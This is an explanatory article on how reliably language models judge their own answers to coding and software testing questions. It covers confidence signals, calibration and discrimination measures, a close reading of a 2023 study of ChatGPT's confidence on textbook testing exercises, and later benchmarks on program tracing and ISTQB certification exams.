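# How reliably language models judge their own answers to software testing and coding questions

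## What does it mean for a model to judge its own answer, and how is that measured?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer a question or write a function from a description. Programmers use these models to write, test and repair software, but some of the output contains errors that are hard to spot at a glance. One easy way to check for errors is to ask the model whether its answer was right, or how sure it is. A self-assessment is any judgement a model makes of its own answer. It may be a yes-or-no verdict (self-verification), a degree of confidence, or a report on finished work. Developers use these judgements when they let a model accept or reward its own work (self-grading) or revise it after a review (self-correction).

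A model that could reliably judge its own answers would save developers a lot of work. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) describe a policy a team might adopt: review high-confidence code lightly, read medium-confidence code carefully, and reject the rest. This works only if more confident answers are more often correct. In *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education*, an early study of this question in software testing, Jalil, Rafi and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT how confident it was after it answered textbook questions. Checking its stated confidence requires an independent judgment of whether the answer is correct and a way to compare that judgment with the confidence, both of which are harder to obtain than they seem.

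### Where a judgement comes from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After `return total /`, for example, it might assign 0.7 to `len`, 0.1 to `count`, and the rest to thousands of other tokens. A selection rule then picks either the most probable token every time ("greedy" decoding) or a random one, weighted by the probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Random draws are one reason the same question can get different answers.

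This procedure does not label any statement as true, so researchers need a separate way to get a model's assessment of its own answer. They have four main methods.

The simplest way to have a model judge its own answer is to show it the question and the answer and ask for a verdict. The model writes the verdict by the same procedure as the answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that a model typically has no explicit way of telling its own earlier text from text that somebody else supplied. Calling an answer the model's "own" therefore means only that the model produced it, and doesn't imply that the model has special insight into how it did so. Some researchers use the phrase more broadly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, study coding agents, which are language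 models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. In their study, one copy of a model does the task and another copy, with different instructions, estimates the chance of success.

Asking a model for its confidence gives more information than asking for a verdict. In a typical request, from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model receives the question with its own full response and must give a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"), which the researchers divide by 100. Such requests vary a lot. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sometimes had the model give its answer and a probability in one reply, and sometimes asked for the probability only in a second round. In other versions, the model had to offer several guesses with a probability for each, or choose among phrases running from "Almost certain"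 to "Almost no chance". They converted the phrases to numbers in two ways, using either a survey of 123 people or how often answers with each phrase were correct on a separate set of questions.

A model's stated confidence, whether in words or as a number, is generated text. The model writes "90" because "90" was a probable continuation, and this need not match any internal measure of confidence.

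Reading the token probabilities requires no question at all. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the only confidence signal that exists "by construction". If $x$ is the question and $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

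The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. A line of code with twenty tokens, each at probability 0.95, gets $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, and a function with a hundred such tokens gets about 0.006. Many researchers therefore average the token probabilities. Spiess and colleagues compute the ordinary mean alongside the product, while *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, the $T$-th root of the product for an answer of $T$ tokens. Either average gives the twenty-token line 0.95 rather than 0.36, so the model's measured "confidence" depends on which calculation the researcher chooses.

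Token probabilities measure how expected a piece of text is, and expected text can be wrong, as when a model repeats a common bug. Correct text can also be improbable, because several good phrasings share the probability between them. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". In code, different variable names split the probability in the same way. Kim and Kang add that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it, so the same answer gets different scores after a bare question and after a prompt that also requests a confidence. Some companies do not release token probabilities for their models, so Tian and colleagues instead sampled ten answers to each question and counted how often the most common one appeared.

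The remaining method combines asking with reading. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question, a proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They then record the probability that the model gives to (A), which they call P(True). This recovers information that a verdict throws away, since "True" at 0.51 and "True" at 0.99 look identical on the page. One complication is that some probability leaks to other tokens, such as "true" in lower case. Spiess and colleagues therefore also compute a normalized version, as do Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*:

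$$\hat{c} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

With 0.60 on "True", 0.15 on "False" and 0.25 scattered elsewhere, the raw figure is 0.60 and the normalized one 0.80.

A model's token probabilities may match its success rate while its stated confidences do not, or the reverse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* therefore recommends that researchers always name the signal they tested. Otherwise, readers can't tell which signal a statement like "the model was 90% confident" refers to.

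### Deciding which answers are right

To check code, researchers mostly use hidden tests, which the model does not see. Each test pairs an input with an expected result, and the code counts as right if it passes them all. Tests accept any program that behaves properly, whereas comparing the code character by character with a known solution would reject a sound program over a variable name. Spiess and colleagues point out that there may be too few tests, that a test may itself be wrong, or that it may be "flaky", passing on one run and failing on the next with the same code. A test that depends on a network connection can be flaky.

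Too few tests is the most stubborn of these problems, and software testing has a vocabulary for explaining it. Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of lecture slides at the University of Virginia, gives the definitions of the textbook *Introduction to Software Testing*. A fault is a static defect in the code. An error is an incorrect internal state that arises when the program executes the fault. A failure is incorrect behaviour that shows on the outside. The following Python function should return the largest number in a list that has at least one entry:

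```python
def largest(numbers):
    result = 0              # fault: should be numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > result:
            result = n
    return result
```

The fault is in the second line, which runs on every call. With the list `[0, 7]`, it causes no error because the first entry is 0, so `result` starts with the correct value. With `[3, 8, 5]`, it causes an error because `result` starts at 0 instead of 3. The loop immediately overwrites the wrong value and the function correctly returns 8, so there is no failure. A failure occurs only when every number in the list is negative. For `[-4, -2]`, the function returns 0 instead of -2.

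According to Praphamontripong's slides, a tester observes a failure only if the test reaches the fault, the fault corrupts the program's state, the corruption spreads to the output or final state, and the tester looks at the part that is wrong. A test that runs `largest([-4, -2])` but checks only that a number comes back would pass. The function would also pass a hidden test suite containing only positive numbers, and a model that had flagged it as broken would be scored as wrong. More generally, the International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) states that testing can show that defects are present but cannot prove that there are none.

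ISTQB uses "error" for the human mistake that puts a defect into the code, while the textbook uses it for a wrong state in the running program. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that the three terms lack consistent meanings across standards, and follows a standard in which "error" covers both the state and the human action. Whether an answer about testing is marked correct can therefore depend on the definition used. If a model were asked to name the error in `largest` and said that the programmer forgot about negative numbers, its answer would be acceptable under the ISTQB syllabus but wrong under the textbook's definition.

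Questions about concepts have no tests to run, so people mark the answers against a published solution. Jalil and colleagues had two authors label each response independently and brought in a third where they disagreed. This guards against one person's mistake, but the labels can still be wrong if the published solution is wrong, or if it gives one of several acceptable answers and the markers follow it too closely. Their scheme also had a label for "partially correct", which is sensible but complicates measurement, because the standard formulas require each answer to be either right or wrong. If five answers in ten are right and one is partly right, the share of right answers, or base rate, is 0.5 or 0.6 depending on whether the partly right answer counts as right.

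Marking answers is even harder when there is no single right text. *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2024) studies short descriptions of what a piece of code does. It counts a description as correct if it is similar enough to one a human wrote, so the base rate of correct descriptions depends on the chosen similarity threshold. Any mistake or arbitrary choice in the marking directly affects the measured quality of the model's self-assessment.

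### Consistency, calibration and discrimination

People who say a model "knows how sure it is" may mean any of three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

A model is consistent if it gives the same judgement when it is asked again or asked differently. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varies the request in small ways that shouldn't affect the judgement. It asks for a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, between 0% and 100%, or between 0 and 10, and swaps the word "probability" for "confidence". Matta and colleagues also require the confidence to stay the same when only the phrasing of the answer changes. They also test whether a model's confidences obey the rules of probability, which a model breaks if it gives 0.9 to each of two incompatible answers. Checking consistency doesn't require knowing the correct answers, which makes it convenient but limits what it can show,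 because a model that always states 100% gives the same judgement however it is asked, even when its answer is wrong.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 80% of the answers it is 80% confident in. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes this condition as $\Pr(Z=1 \mid C) = C$, where $C$ is the confidence and $Z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The idea comes from fields like weather forecasting, where it should rain on 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. The most common failure is overconfidence, which Kaddour and colleagues measure as the average confidence minus the base rate of right answers.

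Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values. A team that has time to review only the ten most doubtful patches out of a hundred needs discrimination but not calibration. Calibration matters if the team wants to accept code unread whenever the predicted chance of a defect is below 5%, because those predictions must match the actual defect rate.

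If a model only says whether its answer is right or wrong, it gives no confidence score to calibrate. The natural measures are then the share of right answers it approves and the share of wrong answers it approves. Overall accuracy can be misleading, because if 80 of 100 answers are right, a model that approves everything gives a correct verdict 80 times but catches none of the 20 wrong answers.

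### Four measures and ten answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on calibration. The researcher sorts the $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\bigr|$$

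The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

A Brier score means little without the base rate $p$. Consider a forecaster with no insight who always states $p$. The right answers, a fraction $p$ of the total, each cost $(1-p)^2$, and the wrong ones, a fraction $1-p$, each cost $p^2$. The sum comes to $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 when half the answers are right but only 0.09 when nine in ten are, so a Brier score of 0.10 is excellent in one setting and worse than useless in the other. The skill score corrects for this by measuring the improvement over that forecaster:

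$$\text{Skill} = \frac{p(1-p) - B}{p(1-p)}$$

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one that always states the base rate scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. Even a small positive score can be good. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is forbidding and the meaning simple. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. With $n_R$ right and $n_W$ wrong answers:

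$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

The bold 1 stands for one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Now take ten answers, five right and five wrong, and three models that differ only in the confidence they state.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Skill score | AUROC |
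|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 0.9 on every answer | 0.40 | 0.41 | -0.64 | 0.5 |
| (b) 0.5 on every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (c) 0.95 on right answers, 0.85 on wrong ones | 0.45 | 0.3625 | -0.45 | 1 |

Model (a) is overconfident. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.40. Each right answer adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$, for a mean of 0.41. All 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

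Model (b) has a perfect ECE but is no use to anyone who must choose which answers to trust. Virk and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster in Los Angeles who knows only that it rains ten days a year. The forecaster gets an ECE of zero by predicting about a 3% chance of rain every day. A low ECE alone is therefore not enough to show that a model can judge its own answers.

Model (c) ranks its answers perfectly, so a user who knew to set the threshold at 0.9 could separate the right answers from the wrong ones without a mistake. But a user who took the numbers at face value would believe that the wrong answers were 85% likely to be right. The model's ECE is slightly worse than (a)'s, though that depends on the bin width. With bins 0.1 wide, the right and wrong answers fall into different bins, and the gaps of 0.05 and 0.85 average to 0.45. With bins 0.2 wide, they share a bin, and the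 ECE is 0.40.

Rescaling adjusts a model's confidences after the model has given them, using a curve fitted to answers already known to be right or wrong. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, a multiplier and a shift.

For model (c), such a curve could push 0.95 up towards 1 and 0.85 down towards 0, which would correct nearly all the error in its confidences. For model (a), the best it can do is turn every 0.9 into 0.5, which gives model (b). Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse" and advise checking the skill score after any rescaling, because ECE will look very good even when this has happened. Kim and Kang note that AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a curve that preserves the order doesn't change it.

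Calibration also depends on both the model and the set of questions, and Matta and colleagues stress that good calibration over a whole set guarantees little about any part of it. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.7 for every task, and gets 90% of the easy half right and 50% of the hard half. Its ECE over the whole set is zero, but it is overconfident by 0.2 on the hard tasks, where a warning would be most useful.

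## What did the 2023 study of ChatGPT on software testing questions find?

Jalil and colleagues tested ChatGPT on material from a software testing course when it was a few months old and still a research preview. Teachers were trying to work out whether students could use it to get through their courses. The team presented the results in April 2023 at ICST, a testing conference. Most of the study concerns how often ChatGPT's answers were right. The part on confidence rests on a single follow-up question, yet researchers still cite it. For example, *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025) repeats the conclusion that ChatGPT's self-reported confidence was not a reliable sign of correctness.

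### The questions and the marking

The questions came from Ammann and Offutt's *Introduction to Software Testing*, a widely used textbook. Jalil and colleagues chose exercises from the first five chapters that have published student solutions, so they could check answers against them. The final version of their paper covers 31 questions, counting each lettered part of an exercise as one. Six required code, nine tested concepts, and sixteen did both.

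The researchers gave ChatGPT the questions as printed, without the chapter text. Because many exercises have several parts about the same program, they tried both a shared chat, where ChatGPT received all the parts and could draw on its earlier replies, and separate chats, where it saw each part on its own. They ran every question three times because ChatGPT can give a different answer each time.

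The markers split each response into an answer and an explanation, and labelled each part correct, partly correct or incorrect. All the markers had taken, assisted with or taught a course based on the book. The solutions had been online since 2020, so some may have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would have raised its score.

### How often ChatGPT was right

When the parts of a question were asked in one shared chat, 49.4% of the answers were correct and another 6.2% were partly correct. In separate chats, the figures were 34.6% and 7.4%. Jalil and colleagues suggest that a model that has already found the fault in one part can use it in the next. But a wrong assumption early in a shared chat sometimes spoiled every later part. In their abstract, they call the benefit of sharing marginal, which understates a gap of 15 percentage points in correct answers.

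ChatGPT's answer and its explanation differed in correctness in only 11 of 93 responses (11.8%). In the first version of the paper, which used a slightly larger set of questions, no wrong answer came with a fully correct explanation. A reader who could judge the explanations would therefore have caught nearly all the wrong answers, but would have had little need for ChatGPT's help with the questions.

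Repeating a question was much less informative. Correctness changed between runs for only three of the 31 questions (9.7%). Since nearly half the answers were wrong, most of the wrong ones must have been wrong every time, so a student who got the same reply twice would have learned little about whether it was correct.

The scores varied widely by type of question:

| Type of question | Correct answers | Share | 95% interval |
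|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5 of 6 | 83.3% | 44–97% |
| Concept | 5 of 9 | 55.6% | 27–81% |
| Both | 5 of 16 | 31.3% | 14–56% |

The last column shows Wilson intervals, a standard estimate of the range of underlying success rates consistent with a small sample. The intervals overlap a great deal. Even the widest gap, between code and mixed questions, is only borderline evidence of a real difference, because a result at least this unusual would occur about 6% of the time if ChatGPT were equally good at both.

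That calculation also wrongly treats the answers as independent. The sixteen mixed questions consist of four about each of four faulty programs, and misreading a program will tend to make several of the answers about it wrong. If the correlation between answers about the same program were 0.5, sixteen answers would carry about as much information as six independent ones, and the interval for mixed questions would run from 9% to 68%.

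The categories are also rough. One "concept" question requires tracing a program's code to find the first wrong state it reaches. Some coding exercises in these chapters have no fixed answer, as Ammann and Offutt (2020) acknowledge in *Solutions to Exercises*, so a marker has to use judgement. The ordering of the three types is plausible, but 31 questions are too few to establish it.

### Why two sets of figures exist

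Some readers will have seen lower scores for the same study. Jalil and colleagues revised the paper, and nearly every number changed:

| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 40 | 31 |
| Correct, shared chats | 37.5% | 49.4% |
| Partly correct, shared chats | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Correct, separate chats | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Partly correct, separate chats | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Answer and explanation differ in correctness | 10.8% | 11.8% |
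| Correctness changed between runs | 15.0% | 9.7% |

The biggest change is in which questions the percentages are based on. In the final version, Jalil and colleagues report that ChatGPT could respond to 31 of the 40 questions they examined (77.5%), and they base the scores on those 31. The textbook has exercises that no chat reply could complete, such as setting up a server that builds and tests software automatically. If ChatGPT had scored nothing on the nine excluded questions, leaving them out would raise the shared-chat score from 37.5% to 48.4%, close to the new figure.

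This can't be the whole explanation, because the same step would raise the separate-chat score to 43.0%, and the final figure is 34.6%. The first version also contradicted itself. Its breakdown of shared chats has both the answer and the explanation correct in 49.2% of responses, which is impossible if only 37.5% of the answers were correct. Some of the revision was probably a correction, so the final figures are the better ones to quote.

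Three runs of 31 questions make 93 responses, but none of the four percentages for shared and separate chats matches a whole number out of 93. All four match a whole number out of 81, which would be three runs of 27 questions. Perhaps Jalil and colleagues left four single-part questions out of this comparison, since shared and separate chats are the same when a question has only one part.

### A missing null check

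One exercise shows both how ChatGPT went wrong and how delicate the marking could be. It concerns a Java function, `oddOrPos`, that should count the entries in a list that are odd or positive. The function keeps its total in `count`, which starts at zero. It goes through the list one entry at a time and runs `count++`, which adds one to the total, whenever this condition is true:

```java
x[i] % 2 == 1 || x[i] > 0
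```

The first half is true when dividing the entry by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, the second half is true when the entry is positive, and `||` means "or".

For the list `[-3, -2, 0, 1, 4]`, the result should be 3, because -3 is odd and 1 and 4 are positive. The function returns 2, so the test that Ammann and Offutt supply with it fails. In Java, dividing -3 by 2 leaves a remainder of -1, not 1, and -3 isn't positive, so the loop skips it. The function still counts positive odd numbers, because they satisfy the second half of the condition.

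The exercise has six parts, which ask a student to:

- (a) explain the fault by proposing a change to the code;
- (b) find an input that never reaches the fault;
- (c) find an input that reaches it without causing an error, meaning a wrong internal state;
- (d) find an input that causes an error but no failure, meaning no wrong output;
- (e) describe the first error state for the list above;
- (f) implement the repair and check that the function now returns 3.

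For part (f), ChatGPT recommended checking for a null (missing) list before the loop. This can't fix the fault, since the list in the test is not null. Ammann and Offutt also specify that the function should throw an exception when the list is null, which the original code already does. Part (f) asks for the repaired function to be run on the test list. Doing so would have returned 2 again and exposed the mistake.

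Jalil and colleagues then rewrote the question to explain that -3 was the odd number, that 1 and 4 were the positive ones, that zero is not positive, and that the answer did not involve a null check. This time ChatGPT correctly changed the first half of the condition to `x[i] % 2 != 0`. But they had already told it which answer to abandon and which number to look at, so its success is little evidence that it could have found the mistake alone.

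The markers labelled ChatGPT's answer to part (d) correct and its explanation incorrect. ChatGPT replied that no input causes an error without a failure, which matches the published solution, but it argued that this is because the code throws an exception when the list is missing and then stops. The real reason is that `count` can only go up. Once the loop has skipped a negative odd number, the total stays too low until the end, so the error always reaches the output.

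Even the "correct" answer depends on a convention. Ammann and Offutt point out that their solution treats the whole condition as one step, and that the answer can change if a tester treats its two halves as separate steps. Their repair replaces `== 1` with `== -1`. For the list `[1]`, the first half is true in the faulty program, which goes straight to `count++`, but false in the repaired program, which has to evaluate the second half. The two programs are briefly at different points, which counts as an error state, yet both return 1, so an error without a failure is possible when the halves are separate steps.

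With ChatGPT's later repair, `!= 0`, that difference disappears, because the first half is true for `[1]` in both programs. So the right answer to (d) depends on how finely the program is divided into steps and on which repair is assumed. Ammann and Offutt make the same point about another of their programs, saying that code has no error states until someone decides what the correct program would have been. A student or model could have a good argument for answering "yes" to (d) and still be marked wrong.

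### A definition that ChatGPT stated and then ignored

The other example that Jalil and colleagues discuss at length involves no code. It concerns coverage criteria, which are rules about what a set of tests must exercise. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement, and branch coverage requires them to take every decision both ways. One criterion *subsumes* another if every set of tests that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage. For the function `largest` in the previous section, one test on `[3]` runs every statement, but the comparison `n > result` is never false, so the test achieves statement coverage but not branch coverage. A test on `[3, 8, 5]` achieves both.

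The question is whether a test set T1 that satisfies criterion C1 must also satisfy criterion C2, given that C1 subsumes C2. Ammann and Offutt's one-line answer is yes, by the definition of subsumption.

ChatGPT replied that T1 "may or may not satisfy C2". In the same response it wrote that C1 "includes all of the requirements of C2", which implies that T1 must satisfy C2. The markers labelled the answer incorrect and the explanation partly correct, because ChatGPT had described subsumption properly. The two contradictory statements are a sentence apart, so a model reviewing its own answer could in principle catch the mistake by reading, without running anything.

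In the first version of the paper, Jalil and colleagues also sorted 14 wrong answers from one run by their apparent cause. They attributed some to missing knowledge. For example, ChatGPT often took "error" to mean a crash or a failure, and it did not seem to know how to decide whether a set of tests satisfies a criterion. They attributed others to a wrong assumption about what mattered in the question, as with the null check. Two answers had both problems. These causes are the researchers' interpretation of the responses, and such interpretations can be uncertain. They attributed the subsumption answer to missing knowledge, for instance, although ChatGPT had just stated the relevant fact.

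### What ChatGPT's confidence was worth

Jalil and colleagues asked ChatGPT how confident it was in its previous response. They did this once per question, which gave them about 31 replies. ChatGPT replied in words, using four expressions, including "Highly confident" and "Confident". The researchers had no reliable way to rank the four, so they counted right and wrong answers separately for each.

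ChatGPT's "highly confident" answers were wrong about half the time, while its "confident" answers were at least three times as likely to be right as wrong. The other two expressions were too rare to support a conclusion.

The sample is too small to show that ChatGPT's answers were worse when it expressed more confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the two main expressions covered twelve answers, with six right among the "Highly confident" and nine among the "Confident". Ranking "Highly confident" above "Confident", as most English speakers would, gives an AUROC of 0.37 for these 24 answers, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. But even if answers with either expression were equally likely to be right, a gap this wide would appear by chance about 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 50% and 75%, a researcher would need about 58 answers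 for each expression.

The evidence for overconfidence is better. If "Highly confident" means at least an 80% chance of being right, six or fewer right answers out of twelve should happen only about 2% of the time. If it means 90%, the chance falls to about one in 1,800. Some sub-questions are related, which somewhat weakens this evidence, as well as the scores by type. Still, a student who saw "Highly confident" had no good reason to trust the answer, so that part of the study's conclusion holds up.

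In the first version of the paper, Jalil and colleagues overstated their result by saying that "Confident" answers were twice as likely to be right as "Highly confident" ones. Their data showed that "Confident" answers were twice as likely to be right as wrong, so about two-thirds were right, compared with half of the "Highly confident" answers. That made "Confident" answers only about a third more likely to be right. In the final version, the ratio of right to wrong "Confident" answers was three to one, so 75% were right, which is one and a half times the 50% for "Highly confident" answers.

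The researchers also concluded that ChatGPT was not well calibrated on software testing questions. Strictly, measuring calibration requires assigning a number to each expression of confidence, as Tian and colleagues later did for theirs. A smaller ambiguity is which part of a response the confidence applied to. ChatGPT expressed confidence once per response, and the researchers compared it separately with the answer and the explanation, although sometimes only one of the two was correct.

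Jalil and colleagues report ChatGPT's confidence for all the questions together, so the paper does not show whether its overconfidence varied by question type. ChatGPT did worst on the questions that mixed code and concepts, getting only 31.3% right. If it used the same expressions of confidence equally often for every type, it was most overconfident on these mixed questions, but the difference could shrink or vanish if it was more hesitant on them.

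No one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The closest study is the much larger *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (Ul Haq and Cabot, 2026), which tested 60 models on 1,171 exam questions but did not ask the models how confident they were.

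## Do models understand the code and concepts they are asked to judge?

In the 2023 study, ChatGPT did worst on questions that combined code with a concept, getting 31% of them right. These questions take several steps, and a mistake in any step can make the answer wrong. A model that reviews its answer has to repeat those steps, so the same mistake can make the review wrong too.

### Three steps in one question

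The function `largest` from the first section wrongly starts `result` at 0. The list `[5, 2]` causes an error but no failure, because `result` starts at 0 instead of 5 and the loop then corrects it. To work this out, a student must recall what "error" and "failure" mean, trace the program, and apply the definitions to the trace.

Someone who thinks an error is a crash will answer "no" even after tracing the code correctly. Someone who overlooks the starting value will also answer "no", because they will see no wrong state. Someone who gets the definition and the trace right will still answer "no" if they think a function that returns the correct number can't have had an error. All three mistakes lead to the same wrong answer, so the answer doesn't show which one was made.

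For illustration, suppose a model recalls the definition correctly 90% of the time, traces correctly 85% of the time and applies the definition correctly 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all three right is

$$0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.612$$

The model is fairly reliable at each step but fails almost four questions in ten. That rate holds only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at the others neither more nor less likely, which is rarely quite true. If the model fails on the same hard questions at every step, it could get as many as 80% right, the rate of its weakest step. If the failures never overlap, they add up to 45% and it gets only 55% right. These figures also hold only if every slip produces a wrong answer, but a model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck.

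A review that repeats the three steps has the same weaknesses. If the model makes new mistakes during the review, it will catch some wrong answers and reject some right ones. If it consistently takes "error" to mean a crash, it will repeat that mistake and approve the wrong answer. Most of ChatGPT's wrong answers in the 2023 study also stayed wrong from one run to the next.

### Following a program without running it

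Researchers have measured tracing more thoroughly than the other two steps. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) gave models a program and an input, but no way to run the code, and asked them to predict either the final output or the values of certain variables at a marked point. The 400 cases came from 371 programs, most of them from programming contests. Each case had one input that led to a short run and another that led to a longer one.

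| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside a loop | Values just after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

"Reasoning" here means the model writes out intermediate work before it answers. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning was the best of the seven settings.

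The last two columns matter most for software testing, because an error is by definition a wrong intermediate value. A model can predict a program's output and still be unable to tell whether the program passed through a wrong state. But the drop from 77% to about 65% has other possible causes, since the questions about variables used a modified program and asked for several values at once in a fixed format. Textbook exercises run for only a few steps, so the 93% figure is the most relevant to them.

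The study does not sort the wrong answers into arithmetic slips, copying mistakes and misreadings of the program, but it does compare shorter and longer runs of identical Python code on different inputs. In 2,397 such comparisons, 528 answers went from right on the shorter run to wrong on the longer one, and 147 went from wrong to right. A model that predicted the shorter run correctly had probably read the code correctly, so many of the 528 failures may be lapses in a long calculation. Some could instead come from misreading parts of the program that the shorter run never reached.

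Errors compound over long runs in the same way as over the three steps. A model that updated its variables correctly on 99.9% of passes through a loop would complete 1,000 passes without an error only 37% of the time. Models can avoid some of this work by finding a formula or recognising a familiar algorithm, and accuracy figures don't show which method they used.

An early mistake can also cause later ones. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how a change would alter the later responses of a service that stores information between requests. Four current models scored between 54% and 62% when they received the correct earlier responses and between 23% and 33% when they did not, which shows that the steps are not independent. Without the correct responses, the models typically made their first mistake within three requests.

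In *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's answers about a single program run were consistent. They asked whether a given line runs, what value and type a variable has afterwards, which line runs next, and what the program outputs. They reasoned that each answer depends on the one before, so a model that gets a later answer right after missing an earlier one is inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of 15 models, averaged 75.0% correct on the four questions but scored only 42.5 out of 100 for consistency.

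That score is less damning than it looks, because it partly repeats the accuracy figures. It gives full marks for four right answers, half marks for the first three only, a quarter for the first two, an eighth for the first alone, and nothing for any other pattern. A model that got everything wrong would therefore score zero without contradicting itself. If GPT-4 Turbo's successes on the four questions had been independent, its accuracy on each would have produced a score of about 35. Its actual score of 42.5 suggests that its successes tended to occur together, in which case multiplying the accuracies slightly understates how often it got all four right.

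The inconsistent answers have at least two possible explanations. Only a few lines can plausibly run next, so a model may guess the right one without knowing the variable's value. It may also infer the output from what the function is supposed to do. Inferring the output this way works well on correct programs, which Chen, Li and colleagues used, but it would be harmful in testing. A model that relied on the name `largest` would predict -2 for the list `[-4, -2]` and miss the fault that makes the function return 0.

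### Exam scores at four levels of difficulty

The broadest evidence on testing concepts comes from Ul Haq and Cabot, who gave 60 models the multiple-choice questions from 30 ISTQB sample exams. The pass mark was 65%. Two models, the preview version of Gemini 3 Flash and the August 2025 release of GPT-5, passed every exam. The GPT-5 release narrowly passed the exam for testers in the gambling industry, with 67.5%. A nearly identical version of GPT-5 failed that exam with 64.2% but passed the other 29.

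ISTQB grades its questions by the skill they test. K1 questions require recalling a term, K2 understanding a concept, K3 applying it, and K4 analysing a situation. The percentages below come from the published counts of correct answers.

| Model | K1: recall (114 questions) | K2: understand (667) | K3: apply (245) | K4: analyse (135) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 98% | 89% | 86% | 81% |
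| GPT-5, August 2025 | 97% | 86% | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 83% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74% | 68% | 53% | 55% |

(The four levels add up to 1,161 questions, ten short of the stated total, which is too few to change the picture.)

All four models did better at recalling terms than at applying concepts. This fits the idea that models fail more often when a question takes more steps, but the exams can't establish it because each level has different questions about different topics. To show that a model knows a concept but fails to apply it, a researcher has to test recall and application of the same concept.

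Sample exams are online, so models may have seen the answers in training. To test for memorisation, Ul Haq and Cabot took questions that the two top models had answered correctly and altered them without changing their meaning. They swapped in synonyms, reordered the options, or added irrelevant sentences or options. In another version, they replaced all the options with irrelevant ones plus "none of the above". GPT-5 answered 482 of its 515 altered questions correctly (93.6%) and Gemini got 471 right (91.5%).

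Most of their success therefore doesn't depend on the exact wording. The changes may not account for the whole drop from 100%, since a model whose answers vary between runs would also get some of the unaltered questions wrong on a second try. GPT-5 made 12 of its 33 mistakes on the "none of the above" version, the only one in which it had to reject every specific answer. Gemini's mistakes were spread more evenly across the versions.

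All 60 models missed the same 15 questions, and some of the official answers to these are doubtful. For a question about a typical input device for gaming, the official answer is a touch screen, although a joystick is among the options. Others of the 15 require several steps of reasoning.

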